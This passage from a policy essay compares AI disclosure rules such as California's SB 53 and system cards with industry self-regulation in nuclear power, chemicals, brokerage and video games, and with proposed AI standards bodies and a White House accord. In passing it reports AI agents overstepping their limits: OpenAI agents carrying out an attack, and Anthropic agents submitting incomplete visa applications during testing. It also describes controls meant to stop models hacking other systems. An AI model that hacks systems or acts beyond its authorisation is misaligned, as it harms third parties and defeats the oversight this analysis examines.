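| Rival developers | Copy good tests and safeguards | They may treat another company's risks as an excuse for their own |

Watchdogs have gone furthest so far in acting on what AI developers publish. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, but outsiders could not see the evidence needed to settle the dispute.

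Investors could become more important, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. A system card that revealed a serious weakness might lower the share price if investors expected lawsuits or a ban. The effect would be harder to see than with toxic chemicals, because a developer usually publishes a system card on the day it launches the model, when good news about the product may push the price up.

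Publishing a system card could make rival developers less cautious. Anthropic's policy lets the company cite similar risks from other developers' models as a reason to go ahead, and a competitor's alarming system card would support that case. Publication would then have changed a developer's conduct but left the public less safe, as with the biscuits that had less sugar but more fat.

The water utilities' experience suggests that developers may respond to their own disclosures more than any outside reader does. An engineer who has to write up a test may discover that nobody ran it properly, and a manager who has to sign the framework may ask who is responsible for each promise, even if no outsider ever reads the documents. The leading companies were already writing system cards before the law, so they have probably had most of this benefit. The law can do more at companies that used to test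 and publish little.

### Whether frameworks are more like emissions figures or policy statements

Safety frameworks resemble modern-slavery statements, in which a company also describes its approach to a list of subjects and decides how much to do. But SB 53 is stricter, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes. There are also few enough developers for the state to notice if one publishes nothing.

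If the comparison with other industries holds, nearly every large developer will publish a framework, and many will write it in general terms that are easy to satisfy, such as OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" expert advice. Companies will change their conduct mainly where they have made a specific promise that somebody can check.

System cards are closer to the pollution inventory, since they report numbers. But those numbers are harder to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and often replaces them between models, whereas a pound of benzene is the same in every factory. Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider other tools when no agreed measures exist, when a risk is hard to communicate, or when an agency lacks the capacity to run the disclosure system. AI lacks agreed measures, and New York's oversight office is so new that it may lack capacity too.

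A critical safety incident is the closest equivalent in SB 53 to a drinking-water violation, because the legislature defined it and every frontier developer must report it. A water utility must tell its customers about its own violations, but California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals. The state could reduce this difference by publishing the number of incidents at each named developer, with sensitive details removed.

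Even then, researchers would struggle to detect an improvement. The national water study had 562,800 yearly observations, while eight AI developers would produce 32 in four years. If the developers reported six incidents one year and four the next, the fall of a third would match the water study's result, but it could easily be due to chance. Counting less serious incidents as well would give researchers more data, but it would also give developers more reason to overlook incidents or classify them as something else. The state would therefore need an independent check on the counts, like the one the EPA's air monitors provided on the factories' figures.

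## How disclosure laws compare with industry self-regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Defenders argue that people who understand a technology write better rules than legislators do and can revise them faster. The results have been as mixed as those of disclosure laws. American nuclear plants became far more reliable under one scheme, while chemical companies in another reduced pollution more slowly than companies that did not join.

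Five questions help to explain why:

- Who writes the standard?
- Who inspects?
- What does the public see?
- Who punishes a member that falls short?
- Why would a reluctant company join?

### Nuclear power: private ratings with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any one plant could close them all.

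INPO writes standards that go beyond the legal minimum set by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators work, examining maintenance and interviewing staff. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and discusses its findings with the utility's chief executive, who has to correct the faults.

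The public sees neither the findings nor the rating, but other chief executives learn how the plants compare. Rees describes annual meetings at which the head of a badly rated plant had to face colleagues who thought he was endangering their businesses. A poor rating can also raise the premium a plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to act, and the two top executives left in 1988. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator having powers that INPO lacked.

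Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the regulator was also imposing many new requirements and every operator had joined INPO, leaving none for comparison. Both bodies could miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that, over several years, acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

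INPO defends confidentiality by arguing that people speak more freely when their words will not reach a newspaper. A campaign group sought safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the regulator, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information. An AI engineer might similarly tell a visiting colleague about a near miss that she would leave out of a system card.

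### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

The chemical industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

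Every member of the association had to adopt codes covering matters such as pollution, emergency planning and the safety of chemical plants. In the 1990s each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which did not publish individual companies' results. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes but had not done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using Toxics Release Inventory data for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release. They measured a company's relative performance by how far its factories were above or below that estimate, and compared changes in members' relative performance with changes at chemical companies outside the programme.

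The members improved more slowly, but their pollution could still have fallen each year. Suppose a typical factory cuts its releases from 100 units to 80, while a member's factory cuts its releases from 130 to 112. The member has reduced its pollution by about 14%, but it has gone from 30% above the typical factory to 40% above it.

Companies with worse pollution records had also been more likely to join. This may be adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the members that most need its good name and least intend to earn it. A company could advertise its membership, do little, and leave the others to improve the industry's image. A later study by Lenox and Nash found less adverse selection in a forestry programme whose trade association did expel members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994),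 a study for an Australian research council, had already found similar collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

Terry Yosie defended the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the industry had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped the programme to improve. Self-regulation can therefore correct its own weaknesses, but in this case it needed independent researchers and the public pollution data that a disclosure law had created.

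Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, found mixed results for Responsible Care. They covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. Plants whose owners belonged to the program released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it, but had about 69% fewer accidents.

One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas nobody may trace a little extra pollution to its source. If so, AI developers may work harder to prevent failures that destroy their own data or embarrass them than to prevent harm to outsiders that is hard to trace. But the accident study's finding depends on how well its statistical method separated the effect of joining from differences in the kind of company that joined.

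### FINRA: brokers who have to join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, funded by its members, that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or ban those that break the rules. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules. The SEC also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from brokers FINRA has punished.

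Federal law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. FINRA does not publish its routine examination reports, but anyone can look up a broker's record of customer disputes and punishments in a free database. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used that database to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Public records had not driven all of these advisers out of the business, but outsiders could not have measured the problem without the records.

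FINRA has also missed major frauds. Its 2009 review found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud for years before the government acted. Bernard Madoff's brokerage also belonged to FINRA, although he ran his larger fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had limited power to examine. The SEC also failed in both cases, so government supervision does not guarantee that fraud is detected.

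*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published by the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, concludes from financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The law also limits what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that wanted to bar a developer from the market would probably face the same objection.

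### Video-game ratings: a promise that outsiders can test

In 1993 US senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to regulate them. The industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) the following year. A publisher describes a game's content to the board and sends footage of the most extreme scenes, and trained raters then assign an age category. The board can fine publishers that withhold relevant content. Ratings are voluntary, but few publishers go without one because the main console makers and large shops will not carry unrated games.

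The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested how well shops followed the ratings by sending in unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds. It did the same for films and music, which have their own voluntary labels. The table shows how often shops sold the teenagers something they should not have.

| Product | First test | Test reported in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Games rated M, for ages 17 and over | 85% (2000) | 13% |
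| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 46% (2000) | 24% |
| R-rated films on DVD | 81% (2003) | 30% |
| Music with a parental warning | 85% (2000) | 47% |

Games went from joint worst to best in the FTC's tests. The FTC had no comparison group without ratings, so its figures cannot separate the effect of the board's work from that of repeated government testing, publicity and threatened laws. But they show that an industry can improve greatly without a legal penalty when an outsider measures its performance in the same way each time.

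Successful self-regulation also protected the video game industry from legislation. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent games to children, and cited the FTC's results as evidence that the voluntary system already did much to prevent such sales. An effective voluntary scheme for AI developers would similarly weaken the case for new laws, though one that only looked effective might do the same.

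The Entertainment Software Rating Board, the video game industry's own ratings body, depends on what publishers show it. In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that the publisher had left on the disc but had not shown the raters. The board changed the rating to adults only, many shops removed the game, and publishers afterwards had to disclose hidden content. A developer that writes its own system card can leave out a model's most troubling behaviour just as easily. Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but they cannot check how the company uses an unreleased one.

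### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a policy that offered lower penalties, and had committed to monitor themselves in return. Short and Toffel examined whether compliance improved at those sites.

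Sites were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because managers only wanted to end the threat. Sites with a poor compliance record were also less likely to keep their promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

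Their study suggests that governments should not rely on self-regulation to reform the worst performers, the companies a safety scheme most needs to change. It also helps explain the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care. Federal inspectors visited nuclear plants constantly, while in the 1990s no outsider routinely checked whether a chemical company followed the industry's codes. But factories that had already broken pollution rules may differ from AI developers in important ways, and Short and Toffel could not randomly assign inspections or threats.

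### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance on subjects such as safety frameworks and evaluations, supports research, and lets members confidentially warn each other about threats and flaws.

The Forum has announced no programme for inspecting, rating or fining its members. Its guidance may improve the industry's methods, but it does not show whether a particular company follows that guidance, and a reluctant developer can decline to join. The Forum therefore shares lessons between companies, as INPO does, but lacks INPO's means of making badly run plants improve.

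### A standards body without an SEC

Some of the same companies want to go further. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-backed standards body and compared it to FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the regulator's success would depend on design choices that officials and companies were then making.

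White House officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to launch the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

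*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists the planned tasks of an AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly working to set up. The organisation would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some of the people involved think the government's testing centre has too few resources to do all the necessary work.

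Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not specified any enforcement powers. This makes the comparison with FINRA misleading, since FINRA is effective largely because brokers have to join and the SEC approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals. A body with none of these features would be closer to Responsible Care, although it could have certified auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s.

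A shared standard would still be useful. If the new body persuaded its members to run the same biological-weapons test in the same way and publish the scores, readers could compare their system cards directly. But the reported plan does not commit the body to publishing members' results.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a single page. Under it, each company is to have four layers of control:

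- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator that does the same from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes no promise to publish the auditor's findings or even the standard the auditor applies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two developers could therefore both report a successful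 audit after very different examinations, and the public might not see the findings of either audit.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators doubt whether the controls are clear or strict enough. However, the FTC, which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, might treat a false claim of compliance with the accord as deception.

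The companies later accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

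An auditor hired on 31 December would start work a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first there may be little to audit against. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor or convened a committee, but those steps are easy to complete. The auditor's findings matter much more, and the accord leaves them private.

The government could still turn the promises into rules. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Jay Clayton, who heads the president's AI task force, said in October that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. SB 53 would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report that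 incident.

The federal government currently has little capacity to check on the companies itself. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Nuclear operators, by comparison, knew that inspectors from a well-staffed agency could close a plant.

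### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | What the public sees | Who punishes | Why a reluctant company joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO and its members | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | No plant ratings | Fellow executives and the insurer; the federal regulator can close a plant | It needs insurance and fears the regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association | Each company assesses itself | Little about any one company | Nobody, in practice | It wants to belong to the trade association |
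| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | Disciplinary records | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC | Federal law requires it |
| ESRB | The board | The board; the FTC tested shops | A rating on each game | The board | Console makers and large shops refuse unrated games |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Nobody | General guidance | Nobody | It wants shared information and a better reputation |
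| White House accord | Each company, with joint standards to follow | An internal team and a hired auditor | No required reports | Nobody, formally | It wants to please the government or avoid stricter rules |
| SB 53 | Each developer | Nobody routinely | The framework and transparency reports | California's Attorney General | The law covers every large developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the Commission; each developer adds detail | The AI Office | Summaries where necessary | The Commission, under the AI Act | Signing makes it easier to show compliance |

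SB 53 and INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, take nearly opposite approaches to who chooses the safety standard and what the public can see. SB 53 lets a California developer choose its own standard but requires the developer to publish and follow it, so specialists can at least object if it is too lenient. INPO's teams evaluate plants against a standard the utility cannot choose, but the public never learns the scores.

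INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants and publishes many of its findings. Residents have another source of information, and the government can act if peer pressure fails. The White House accord allows similar secrecy without such a regulator, so it is hard to defend by pointing to INPO's success.

The accord goes further than SB 53 on inspection, since California does not require a developer to hire an auditor. The two could work together. If the companies agreed on a demanding test and each promised in its California framework to run it, the state could enforce an industry standard that would otherwise be unenforceable, at least until a company revised its framework.

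The EU's Code comes closest to FINRA's arrangement, because a public authority supervises a standard that companies helped to shape. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in July 2025, but the AI Act's underlying duties still applied to the company. The Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent duties for companies that stay out.

In the Tuck School of Business article, King says effective self-regulation schemes share an outside threat that disciplines members, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. The American AI schemes have a forum, and their members face a threat because states are passing laws and the FTC is investigating. Impartial checks are their weakest part, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and outsiders may not see the result.

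### Whether AI developers share a common fate

Nuclear operators policed each other partly because they expected to suffer for each other's mistakes. Under federal law, if an accident's costs exceed a plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives operators a financial reason to find faults at each other's plants.

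AI developers have some of the same reasons to worry about each other. The FTC opened an investigation of several companies in the same year that OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that incidents such as the one at Hugging Face had made agreements to slow down "more viable" among American laboratories, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The accord and the planned standards body followed within weeks.

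But the developer responsible still bears much of the cost. California sued only OpenAI over the July attack, and a customer who loses confidence in one company's agents can buy another's. In the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies, so one utility gained nothing when another's reactor closed. Anthropic and Google could gain customers if regulators suspended an OpenAI model. They therefore have less reason than the utilities did to help a struggling rival, and more reason to hide their best safety methods if those methods help sell the product.

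Even if all AI companies shared equally in the harm from any one company's incident, that would not make each of them behave well. Suppose a safeguard costs one developer $100 million and removes a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the industry $6 billion. The safeguard saves the industry an expected $300 million. But if six companies would split the loss equally, the developer that pays for the safeguard saves itself only $50 million, so it does better by not buying it. The other five have the same incentive, so none of them buys the safeguard and all six remain exposed to the risk.

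Each company in this example has good reason to set up a scheme that makes everyone buy the safeguard, and then to cheat on it. A penalty of slightly more than $50 million would remove the temptation if cheats were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. This is why Responsible Care's lack of sanctions mattered so much, and why SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not be enough by itself to change a company's decision.

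### Developers outside the scheme or the country

A voluntary scheme has the least effect on companies that do not want to join. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Meta signed the White House accord, which lets each company design its own controls, but according to the Wallstreetcn article, the new standards body will probably not cover Meta at first, or many developers of open models. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but were not among the accord's six signatories.

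The founding companies could also write standards that suit themselves. A rule that required expensive tests before release would be easy for Google to meet and hard for a small developer that gives its models away. Baker Botts notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned companies against using safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat". The SEC's power to reject FINRA rules that restrict competition unnecessarily provides some protection against this, but the planned AI body would have no such supervisor.

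Foreign developers are harder to include. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, are a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many open-weight models come from China. If a self-regulatory scheme added two months of testing to every American release, its members would give up nearly half that lead. A dangerous ability could still become freely available a few months later. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are genuine but American companies also have commercial reasons to fear cheaper rivals.

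Older self-regulation schemes put pressure on companies that had not joined by controlling something every company needed. Brokers need legal permission to trade, nuclear plants need insurance, and game publishers need a place in the console makers' shops. Cloud companies could apply similar pressure in AI by refusing to host models whose developers had not met a common standard. This would affect many foreign models that American businesses rent through the cloud, but a customer with enough chips could still download the weights and run them on its own computers.

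A disclosure law can compel a domestic company to publish what it would never volunteer, but, like self-regulation, it is hard to apply abroad. SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based, so in principle it could cover a Chinese developer with enough revenue. But California would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. The EU can threaten to keep a company out of its market, which matters to a developer that sells there but not to one that just posts a model online for free.
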